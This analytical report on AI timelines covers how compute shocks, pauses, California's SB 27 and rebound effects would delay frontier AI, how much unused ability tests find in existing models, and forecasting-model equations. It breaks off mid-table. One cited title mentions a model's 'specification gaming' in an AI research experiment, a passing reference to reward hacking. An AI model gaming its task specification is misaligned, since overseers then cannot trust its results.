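Two of these ideas are now in a California bill, SB 27, which state senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December. It would cap the share of compute that the largest developers devote to frontier research and make them wait before using new models in that research. Both rules would start on 1 April 2027, but the bill leaves the size of the cap and the length of the wait blank. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* and think it might, "quite optimistically", gain about a year.

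They also found a serious loophole in the bill, which ignores models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Algorithms have probably improved enough that a new model below that limit can beat the larger, older ones that the wait would allow, so companies could do their research with small models. Independent checks of how companies divide their compute wouldn't start until October 2028. The bill also has to become law, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed state rules on frontier AI.

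### Capture, antitrust and China

Axios reported in December that Sacks had dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company wants rules that protect it from competitors. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan has also had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Supporters can answer that it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so start-ups would avoid the cost. That only partly answers the objection, because a rule that freezes the order of the leading companies still benefits whoever is ahead. Lifland and colleagues point out that simple limits on compute are harder to skew in one company's favour than case-by-case approval.

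Companies that agree to slow down may also break competition law. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work needn't wait for one. A law requiring a slowdown would largely avoid the problem, since each company would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with rivals.

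Foreign competition limits more firmly how long one country can hold back. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the United States leads China by 4 to 8 months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because China learns so much from their models and algorithms. A slowdown in the United States alone could therefore delay the global frontier by perhaps a year before American leaders felt pressure to speed up again.

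They add that American laboratories can't yet protect their models from foreign spies. If China would steal the models that come from racing ahead, slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead. This depends on companies using the time for security. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues during its recent delay, though it hasn't published how serious they were.

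A longer pause would need China's agreement. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July by the AI Futures Project, proposes an international deal that could gain years or even decades of extra time. Companies would publish all their AI research, and governments would modify data centres to run models but not train them. Both sides would also have to find hidden data centres. None of the equipment for modifying or finding data centres is ready, which is largely why the employees' letter asked governments to start developing it.

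### The rebound when a pause ends

Even a pause that everyone obeys may delay frontier AI by less than the length of the pause. Chip plants would keep producing and researchers would keep having ideas, and companies could use all the accumulated chips and ideas once the pause ended. In an earlier example, training compute and algorithms each improved threefold a year, so effective compute grew 81-fold in two years. The table applies the same rates to a two-year ban on frontier training. In the first row, research continues but algorithms improve only twofold a year.

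| What stops for two years | Effective compute available afterwards, relative to the start | Months behind the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 36 times | 4 |
| Training and research | 9 times | 12 |
| Training, research and growth in chips | No change | 24 |

A two-year ban on training alone would leave AI only about half a year behind, even though developers would need a couple of extra months for the first large training run afterward. Progress just after the ban would be extremely fast, which worries people who want a slowdown for safety reasons, because society would have little time to adjust to a large jump in capability.

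The example probably exaggerates the rebound. Investors would buy fewer chips if companies couldn't train better models to sell, and engineers who had spent two years without large training runs would make mistakes on the first new ones. People who propose a pause also value the two years for safety research and building stronger institutions, even if AI later caught up with its old trend.

Lifland and colleagues worry that under an international deal, years of unused chips would pile up like "dry tinder". Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", intended to keep either side from exploiting the stockpile if the agreement collapsed. They worry less about a domestic slowdown because it probably couldn't last long enough to build up as many unused chips. Phasing out a domestic rule gradually would also reduce the jump when it ended, but competing companies would press for a quick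 end.

### What would settle it

Release dates can't show whether a rule has slowed development, because a company may have a much better model that it hasn't released. Outside evaluators would need access inside the laboratories to record when models reach each new level of capability. METR already has that kind of access at Anthropic, which makes the company's current restrictions a useful trial. If Anthropic's internal models keep improving at the same pace through the pause in releases and the delay to pretraining, research is driving progress, and rules on release or training alone will do little to slow it. If improvement slows by about as much as training does, that supports the view that progress depends on compute. The evidence would be better if Anthropic let METR publish how the company divided its compute over those months, since a company can make up for a delayed training run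 by giving more chips to reinforcement learning.

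## How much unused ability tests have found in existing models

If testers can greatly raise a finished model's scores without training a new one, that would support the view that existing models hold much unused ability, and AI could keep improving for some time after a shock stopped larger training runs. If they can raise scores only slightly, new abilities depend on new models, as the compute view implies. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that keep the model fixed and change its agent software, its running time or the number of attempts it gets.

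### Agent software

Better agent software used to make a large difference. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, to compare the strongest models in a minimal loop with the strongest models in the best software that outsiders had built. In late 2024, the better software raised the average success rate by almost 40%. A new model in the minimal loop usually scored lower than the best agent built on the previous generation of models.

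That gap had started to close by the time of the report, which covers models released up to October 2025. AISI couldn't tell whether agent software had become less useful, whether its developers hadn't yet caught up with the newest models, or whether SWE-bench had become too easy to show a difference.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026) suggests that the gain had largely gone, at least for coding. METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. It had already measured both models with its own general-purpose software, which for Opus 4.5 was a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. METR resampled the results many times to check whether the differences could be chance. Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than METR's software in 50.7% of the samples,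 and Codex did so in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The comparison may be slightly unfair to the commercial products, because their makers expect a person to check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though no user was there to reply. Even so, the great deal of engineering that companies had put into both products produced no measurable gain in autonomous work, probably because developers now train models to plan and use tools, which earlier agent software had to do for them.

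Gains may be larger where developers have done less of this. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that its agents had passed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). But Slater has a product to sell, and Armadin used additional training and human expertise as well as software.

### Running time

Hacking tests also show the largest gains from longer runs. AISI and the testing company Irregular let models work far longer than testers usually allow, up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's case. Software condensed the record of earlier work so that the model could keep track of it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. An average run at the higher limit cost about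 $10.

In *More compute, more capability*, AISI later converted such gains into time horizons. The best models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. That sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that horizons double every 4.7 months, which makes the increase equivalent to about 13 months of progress. The trend is about 60% steeper with the larger budget, and at that rate the increase is equivalent to about 8 months.

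These figures are rough. AISI has said elsewhere that without the 2.5-million cap, models solve so many of its tasks that it can't calculate horizons. A forecast that extends a trend measured with generous budgets already includes much of what longer runs can add, so a forecaster who adds the full gain on top counts part of it twice.

The gains depend heavily on the type of work. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores on two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks running longer helps when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. But a larger budget doesn't always help on software tasks. When METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, its time horizon barely changed.

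Each further gain also costs more. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If the pattern held, gaining another 25 points would take 25 times as many tokens, or 1.25 billion. At the same price per token, a single attempt would cost about $250. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It falls at first as the budget grows, then rises because extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong.

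An experiment on AI research found a limit that more tokens didn't overcome. Each model had five runs of up to 100 million tokens to shorten the training time of a small image classifier. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on the record of 1.98 seconds, so the experimenters gave them an easier starting point, a solution that took 2.59 seconds. The newer Claude Fable 5 did best.

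### Choosing among models and attempts

Models fail on different questions, and the same model can fail a question on one attempt and answer it correctly on another. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores could rise if the best model and attempt were always chosen for each question. They ran 21 models ten times each on 16 benchmarks covering coding, reasoning, medicine, factual accuracy, following instructions and agent work. The table shows the averages, with a separate column for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard test of command-line agents.

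| Method | Average accuracy | Average cost per question | Accuracy on Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model for each benchmark | 82.4% | $0.17 | 40.8% |
| Best model for each question | 88.8% | $0.08 | 49.0% |
| All models once, perfect judge picks the answer | 91.7% | $0.93 | 57.4% |
| All models ten times, perfect judge picks the answer | 95.2% | $9.34 | 74.2% |

Fowler and colleagues summarise these results as 54% fewer errors from choosing the best model for each question, and 82% fewer from ten attempts with a perfect judge. Both figures average the percentage reductions on each benchmark, which gives easy tests a lot of weight. A rise from 97.4% to 99.5% on a Python test counts as an 80% reduction in errors, while the eight-point rise on Terminal-Bench counts as 14%. The average accuracies in the table give smaller reductions of 36% and 73%.

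The bigger problem is that the judge always picks the right answer if any attempt contains it. Ten random guesses on a four-option question would include the right answer 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94), so a perfect judge would give the guesser a score of 94%. On GPQA, which has four options per question, the 21 models together scored 100% with one attempt each, but that shows very little about how often a user could have identified the right answer.

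Much of the gain from repeated attempts is lost if the judge checking the answers is only fairly good. In the earlier example, a model with a 10% success rate made 20 attempts and got about two right. A judge that approves 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones would approve about 1.8 of each, so a user who picked one of the approved answers would be right only half the time. Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a free and perfect judge, but they also call the gains achievable today. The gains are achievable for code with thorough tests and for proofs that a program can check, but not for most office work.

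Combining a model's attempts sometimes helps even without a judge. Goemans and colleagues cite a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that matched OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini by repeatedly merging its own solutions. That is impressive for a small model, but better models already had this ability.

Repeated attempts can make up part of the difference between one model generation and the next. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four, while Astra solved 88.0% in one. Three extra attempts therefore closed 40% of the gap between the models, assuming the user could recognise a success.

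### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Training an existing model further could achieve more than any of these methods, but researchers disagree about where the improvement comes from. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers, could teach the model something new, or it could make the model more likely to use a line of reasoning that it already found occasionally.

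Researchers try to separate the two with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table shows an invented example with one model and two problems.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, before training | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| One attempt, after training | 60% | 0% | 30% |
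| 256 attempts, before training | 100% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 256 attempts, after training | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The trained model is five times as good in ordinary use, but it solves fewer problems than the base model when each can try 256 times. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models in 2025, and argued that reinforcement learning hadn't given them any reasoning ability that their base models lacked. On this reading, the base models already had the ability behind the gains.

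In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reply that a fall in pass@256 can hide new abilities. Training usually samples about eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the model's success rate is probably around 1 in 8, and its chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or practically zero. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256 but still makes the model's answers less varied, which can make it lose the ability to solve other problems.

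They tested this on a Qwen maths model with 7 billion parameters. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, accuracy on harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% when the model had one attempt at each problem, and fell from 75.2% to 70.6% when it had 256. But the model also learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that went unsolved in eight attempts, accuracy with 256 attempts rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks.

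This is good evidence that a lower pass@256 doesn't prove that nothing new was learned, but weaker evidence that the new abilities were entirely absent before. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some of the "new" abilities may have already been present at a very low rate.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can overcome a practical obstacle in training. If every attempt at a problem fails, ordinary reinforcement learning has no success to reward, so the model learns least from the problems that would most extend its abilities.

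Studies of models' internal workings disagree too. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 features (patterns of internal activity) that had no measurable link with reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. In November, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concluded that training changed which answers a model gave without reshaping how it represented arithmetic errors internally. Both could be right, since they looked for different things. A survey from August, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), attributes many of the conflicting results to differences in how well the base model already suited the task. It adds that the base model, the task and the length of training affect how much reinforcement learning can improve a model.

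The dispute matters less for timelines than for how long the gains could last. If training turns an answer that a model finds once in 10,000 attempts into one it finds half the time, users have in practice gained an ability, and the company needed working chips to provide it. But if Yue and colleagues are right, a company that couldn't train a new base model would eventually run out of unused ability to bring out in the old one. Experiments on small models are a poor guide to when that would happen at the frontier, where companies train for much longer and on many more kinds of problems.

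### Discoveries made with existing models

Some abilities go unnoticed because nobody has asked for them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found it in 60 hours using about $100,000 of computation. METR had tested an early version of that model by May, so the ability had gone unused for at least two months. The model also needed some encouragement in its prompts. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, quotes a prompt that included the words "we are not looking for low hanging fruit".

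People have tried some of the same mathematics problems on both public and unreleased models, which gives a better idea of how common such hidden abilities are.

| Problems | Solved by an unreleased OpenAI model | Solved by public models |
|---|---|---|
| First Proof, 10 research problems, February 2026 | Probably at least 5 | 2 |
| 10 open problems, published in August 2026 | 10 | At least 5 |
| About 4,000 open problems, October 2026 | 372, some only in part | No published comparison |

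First Proof is a set of ten problems from mathematicians' unpublished work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten, and eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* gives the scores.

In August, OpenAI's unreleased model Astra solved ten open mathematics problems. Within a day, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had solved five of them with Claude Fable, which had been public since June, using a generic prompt and no internet access. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, concludes that there had been an overhang of proofs that existing models could find if somebody asked. But the overhang was fairly recent. A month before the announcement, an expert on quantum parallel repetition had tried GPT-5.5 on that problem, one of the ten, and the model made little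 progress.

Alpöge also knew which problems to choose. OpenAI had tried other problems without success and didn't report how many. Marcus, in *Two critical updates re*, therefore complained of "a numerator without a denominator" and suggested that the real advance may have been finding out which problems AI could solve. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, proposed choosing a set of problems beforehand and counting every failure.

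The October release came closer to that. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly 9% produced a result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classifies 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. It estimates very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computation. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole search cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits the results to an internal frontier model. Nobody has published a run of an older public model on the same 4,000 problems, though many laboratories could afford one.

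Public models could therefore match about half of the unreleased models' successes in the two cases where a comparison exists. That is a lot of unused ability, but it is unusually easy to draw out in mathematics, because a program can often check a proof and one correct proof in a hundred attempts is enough.

### Reliability and paid work

Most work depends more on what a model does every time than on its best attempt. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, contains 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right on every repetition and on close variants of each question. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less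 with visual perception than with text. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time would complete a 20-step job without a mistake only 54% of the time.

No model in Hong's test met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its own staff. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index. In research tasks the models relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. Agent software could make a model try several approaches, but a model that prefers its own worse work is a poor judge of which approach to keep.

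Results on paid freelance projects suggest that much of the recent progress came with new models. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent's work on these projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Agent software also improved over that year, so a 2025 model would probably score above 2.5% with today's tools. But its score would have to rise more than sixteenfold to match Fable 5.2's, and none of the experiments on fixed models found a gain close to that on comparable work.

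### Slow adoption

Society has used less of what existing models can do than AI companies have. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

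Security and mathematics already show a delay between finding something and using it. METR's *Q* (2026), a note on how much discovery has accelerated, found that AI accounts for most of the additional flaws reported this year in cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used software projects. But databases of flaws that attackers have exploited are growing much more slowly than databases of known flaws. In mathematics, paper submissions in some areas have doubled in less than a year, and Marcus cites a warning from the mathematician Terence Tao about "proof indigestion".

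Slow adoption could help AI companies survive a shock. If customers still had years of useful changes to make with today's models, revenue could keep growing even after the models stopped improving.

### How much progress the reserve could replace

These results support only a rough estimate, which must separate work that a program can check from work that needs judgement. For checkable work, better set-ups and longer runs could probably match three to six months of normal progress. The hacking tests suggest 8 to 13 months, but METR found almost no unused ability in software, and repeated attempts on SRE-Bench provided less than half the gain of one model generation. The mathematical results also fit the three-to-six-month range, since a public model about two months old could reproduce half of Astra's results.

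Further reinforcement learning could add to that. It seems to have added 22 points in Kaplan's comparison, equal to around a year and a half of progress at the frontier's recent pace, if Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's are similar enough to compare. Companies have already gained much of that, but a second effort that brought a quarter to a third as much would add roughly five or six months.

| Situation | Progress the reserve could replace in checkable work | In open-ended work |
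|---|---|---|
| No new base models, existing chips still running | 8–12 months | 0–4 months |
| No new base models and most chips lost | 1–3 months | Close to none |

The easiest gains from existing models would come first, so a six-month halt to larger training runs might barely slow progress in coding and mathematics. A two-year halt would still leave AI 12 to 16 months behind in those fields. In open-ended work, the delay would be nearly as long as the halt. The estimate of gains from existing models could be much too low if somebody found another method as productive as reasoning, but forecasters can't count on that happening during a particular shock.

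### What would settle it

A laboratory could test the estimate by giving a well-funded team six months to improve a year-old model using today's agent software. One group would change only the set-up, while another could also use reinforcement learning. Both would then attempt new, private tasks, including open-ended work that experts grade by hand, with no answer key to help them choose among attempts. If the old model matched one released six months after it, its unused ability would be equivalent to about six months of progress in that kind of work. Using an open-weight model would let anyone check the result, and repeating the test each year with a newer model would show whether the amount of unused ability is growing or shrinking.

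## How long a shock would delay capability, according to the models

Forecasters can estimate the delay from a shock by running a model twice, once with the compute they expect and once with less, and comparing the dates when AI reaches a given milestone. The longer the delay, the more it supports the compute view over the software view. In the simulations so far, the delay ranges from six months to nine years, and much of that range comes from how close AI is to the milestone when the shock hits.

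### The simulated shocks

The first five rows of the table use the AI Futures Model or its equations for software progress. Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Shock | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compute stops growing at the start of 2027 | Kokotajlo's settings, with the Automated Coder otherwise due in early 2030 | Automated Coder in 2039, about 9 years late |
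| Compute stops growing at the start of 2029 | The same | Automated Coder in March 2031, about 1 year late |
| A company's research compute falls tenfold and stays there | Equal cuts to experiments, AI researchers and training | Progress about 6 times slower than on frozen compute (80% interval: 3.5 to 8) |
| The leading laboratory loses 90% of its present and future compute, and the chip supply chain comes under attack | Strike long before superintelligence | Superintelligence about 7.5 years late |
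| The same | Strike shortly before superintelligence | About 6 months late |
| Compute growth halves | Formula of Whitfill and colleagues, no automated research | Time horizons grow half as fast |
| Compute follows OpenAI's spending plans | The same formula | One-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029 |

The baseline for the tenfold cut is a company whose compute has stopped growing, which is already progressing more slowly than normal.

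### Why the date of a freeze matters so much

A compute freeze at the start of 2027 lengthens the time to the Automated Coder from three years to 12, so progress runs at a quarter of its normal speed. A rough calculation gives the same answer. About half of the growth in effective compute comes from larger training runs, and a freeze stops that half immediately. The other half comes from better software, which depends on research effort. In the model, ten times the experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold, so compute that doubles or triples each year raises it 1.3- to 1.55-fold a year. Hiring raises it a further 1.1- to 1.2-fold. Compute growth therefore accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort, and without it software progress eventually drops to around 30% of its normal rate.

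That drop takes years, because a freeze leaves a laboratory with all the chips it already has for experiments and removes only those it would have added later. Averaged over the 12 years, software progress runs at about half its normal rate, and half of a half is a quarter. The calculation ignores automation, which could change the result in either direction. AI coders add labour, but in the model no amount of coding labour can raise research effort more than 15-fold without more compute.

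By 2029, two more years of growth would have given the laboratory four to nine times as much compute, and the Automated Coder would be only 14 months away. A freeze in 2029 would hardly slow software progress before the Automated Coder arrived, and would delay that milestone by only one year. But superintelligence would come almost four years late, because the step from the Automated Coder to superintelligence would take four years instead of 1.3.

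The nine-year delay may already be out of date for Kokotajlo, whose August median for the Automated Coder was November 2027. A freeze in January 2027 would come ten months before that date. This is much more like the 2029 case than the original 2027 one, and suggests a delay of perhaps a year. Lifland's August median was January 2030, so for him a delay of many years is still plausible. Two forecasters can therefore disagree widely about how long the same shock would delay capability simply because they disagree about how near the milestone is.

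### A tenfold cut in research compute

Older models calculate effective compute by multiplying all the training compute a company has ever used by the efficiency of its current software. This works while compute grows smoothly but not after a sudden cut, so the model needs a different calculation to simulate one.

Suppose a laboratory has used 100 units of training compute and normally adds 100 a year. A shock reduces this to 10 a year, while its algorithms become three times as efficient over the following year. An older model can treat the shock in two ways:

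- It can cut the past total tenfold as well, which gives (10 + 10) × 3 = 60 units of effective compute after a year. The laboratory would have become less capable, although it still has its best model.
- It can keep the past total, which gives (100 + 10) × 3 = 330. The new algorithms would then have improved training runs that finished before anyone invented them.

The more realistic method weights each unit of compute by how efficient the laboratory's software was when it used that compute. New compute is on average about 1.8 times as effective as the old, so the total is 100 + 10 × 1.8 = 118. Without the cut, it would have been about 280. The AI Futures Project added this method to its model in August 2026, partly to predict the effects of policies that reduce compute.

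The resulting slowdown, N, follows from two equations. Q is effective compute, T is the compute spent on training each year, S is software efficiency and X is experiment compute:

growth rate of Q = T × S / Q

growth rate of S ∝ X^ζ / S^β

As in Kwa's model, ζ measures how much compute helps and β measures how quickly improvements get harder. If the stock of chips is fixed, Q and S eventually grow at the same rate. We can compare two companies when each reaches the same Q, one with its full compute and the other with a tenth as much.

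1. The second company progresses N times more slowly. By the first equation, its software must then be 10/N times as efficient as the first company's, because it reached the same capability with less training compute.
2. By the second equation, it improves its software more slowly for two reasons. It runs fewer experiments, which costs a factor of 10^ζ, and it has already found more of the easy improvements, which costs a factor of (10/N)^β.
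3. So N = 10^ζ × (10/N)^β, and solving for N gives

N = 10^((ζ + β) / (1 + β)).

If ten times the compute raises effort 2.5-fold, ζ is about 0.4. With β = 1.7, N is then about 6. The shortage of experiments slows software progress 2.5-fold, and having fewer easy improvements left slows it another 2.4-fold.

If improvements hardly got harder (β near 0), the slowdown would only match the 2.5-fold loss of research effort. If they got harder extremely fast, the slowdown would approach a factor of ten, because better software could not make up for the missing compute. With ζ fixed at 0.4, the 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 corresponds to values of β from about 0.3 to 5, so this exponent is very uncertain. Most of the uncertainty in the simulations comes from the current rate of software progress. The estimate of ζ comes from a poll of AI researchers.

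Kwa's smaller model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, uses quite different values. The middle of his ranges is roughly 0.7 for ζ and 0.65 for β, for which the formula gives a slowdown of 6.5. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but it is partly luck, because the higher ζ offsets the lower β.

For smaller cuts, the size of the cut replaces the 10 in the formula. Losing half of all research compute would slow progress 1.7-fold, and a fivefold cut, like the one in the AI Futures Project's proposal for American companies, would slow it 3.5-fold. The 3.5-fold slowdown is much larger than the halving of research speed that Kwa's rule implies, because the company would also have less compute to train models using its discoveries.

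Progress first slows tenfold, because training does, and the slowdown then eases towards sixfold as software improves. A cut two years before the Automated Coder slows progress about fivefold in the median simulation. The real slowdown might be somewhat larger, because the model treats training as one continuous run. Having a tenth of the compute would slow a company more if it had to start a new model from scratch.

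The delay also depends on how long the cut lasts. At a sixth of the speed, a company makes four months of progress in two years, so a two-year cut delays it by about 20 months relative to frozen compute. The same cut would have to last for many years to cause a delay of many years.

The same reasoning applies in reverse when chips accumulate during a pause and progress then resumes. The deal that the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 under the plan, after software progress had paused around 2030. If the deal then collapsed, the formula implies that progress would resume about 36 times as fast as it would have with 2030's compute. The formula isn't reliable over so large a range, but it shows how a collapse could undo much of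 the delay the deal had gained.

### Modelling choices can matter as much as shocks

In the AI Futures Model, changing the assumption about whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, a larger effect than that of any shock in the table. Kwa argues in his note for METR that time horizons are too poorly defined to settle whether doublings get easier. His own model doesn't use time horizons, so it is less sensitive. Even with β at 0.9, near the top of his range, the median date for 99% automation of AI research moves only to 2034.

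Kokotajlo tried a similar change in December 2025. When he replaced accelerating growth in time horizons with a plain exponential and kept his other settings, his forecast for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to the roughly four months seen in recent models, the forecast moved up to 2030.

The remodelling that month had an effect of the same size. The group had previously forecast a Superhuman Coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. With Lifland's median settings, the old model put it in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five-year difference:

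| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect from AI research before the milestone | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute included as an input | 1 year |
| New estimates for other settings | 1 year |

The old model assumed that software progress never got harder, and an error in it exaggerated how much AI would help before the milestone. With exponential growth in time horizons instead, the old model gave September 2028, and the difference shrank to a little over three years.

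Two of the five years came from the treatment of compute, without any crash or war. An older model by Davidson moved in the opposite direction. It originally predicted general AI in 2040, but compute and algorithms improved faster than he expected, and the updated model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Errors in forecasting the ordinary growth of AI's inputs can therefore shift the predicted date by as much as a serious shock would.

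Estimates of delay can still be useful, because a delay is the difference between two runs with the same settings, and an error that shifts both dates equally cancels out. Errors in β don't cancel, because they change how well software can replace compute. Errors about how far away the milestone is don't cancel either, because the delay from a freeze depends on that distance.

### How the AI Futures forecasts have moved

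The group's past forecasts also give an idea of how large errors can be. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) collects its authors' median dates for general AI, which they now define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The earliest entries are rough because the authors reconstructed them from statements about related milestones.

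| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

When *AI 2027* was published in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but both of their medians were already later. Several newspapers nevertheless reported the new model's later dates as a retreat from a confident prediction of 2027. Some articles exaggerated the change by comparing 2027 with the new model's median.

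The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Newly tested models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The war with Iran had lasted more than a month by April, but it wasn't among the group's listed reasons for the changes.

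By August the medians were November 2027 and January 2030. The group also compared actual progress with its *AI 2027* scenario and found it was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

The forecasters also agreed at that time to assume the fastest technically feasible pace, so older dates may differ from newer ones partly because the question changed slightly.

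### Adding a shock to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of a shock that would delay a milestone by eight years. The average date moves 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 years later, but other parts of the forecast move by different amounts. The table shows the effect of this shock on an invented forecast.

| | Without the shock | With a 20% chance of it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | End of 2027 | Early 2028 | 2 months |
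| 50% chance by | End of 2030 | Spring 2032 | 15 months |
| 90% chance by | End of 2036 | Autumn 2040 | Almost 4 years |

No delayed case can arrive before the mid-2030s, so the new median depends only on the 80% of cases without a shock. It falls when the original forecast reaches 62.5%, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. In this example the original forecast reaches 60% at the end of 2031 and 70% a year later, so the new median falls in spring 2032. The 90% date moves much further because the delayed cases make up much of the late tail.

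The median usually moves less than the average, but it can move by more than 1.6 years if the original forecast spreads its later probability over several decades, as Lifland's does. In such a forecast, the cumulative probability can take years to rise from 50% to 62.5%.

A forecaster also has to combine the risk of a shock with its timing. This example uses the 10% annual risk of an invasion of Taiwan that the prediction markets implied, treats an invasion as a permanent freeze in compute, and assumes the Automated Coder would otherwise arrive in early 2030. The delays for 2027 and 2029 come from the simulations, but the four-year delay for 2028 is a guess.

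| War at the start of | Chance | Delay | Contribution to the average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
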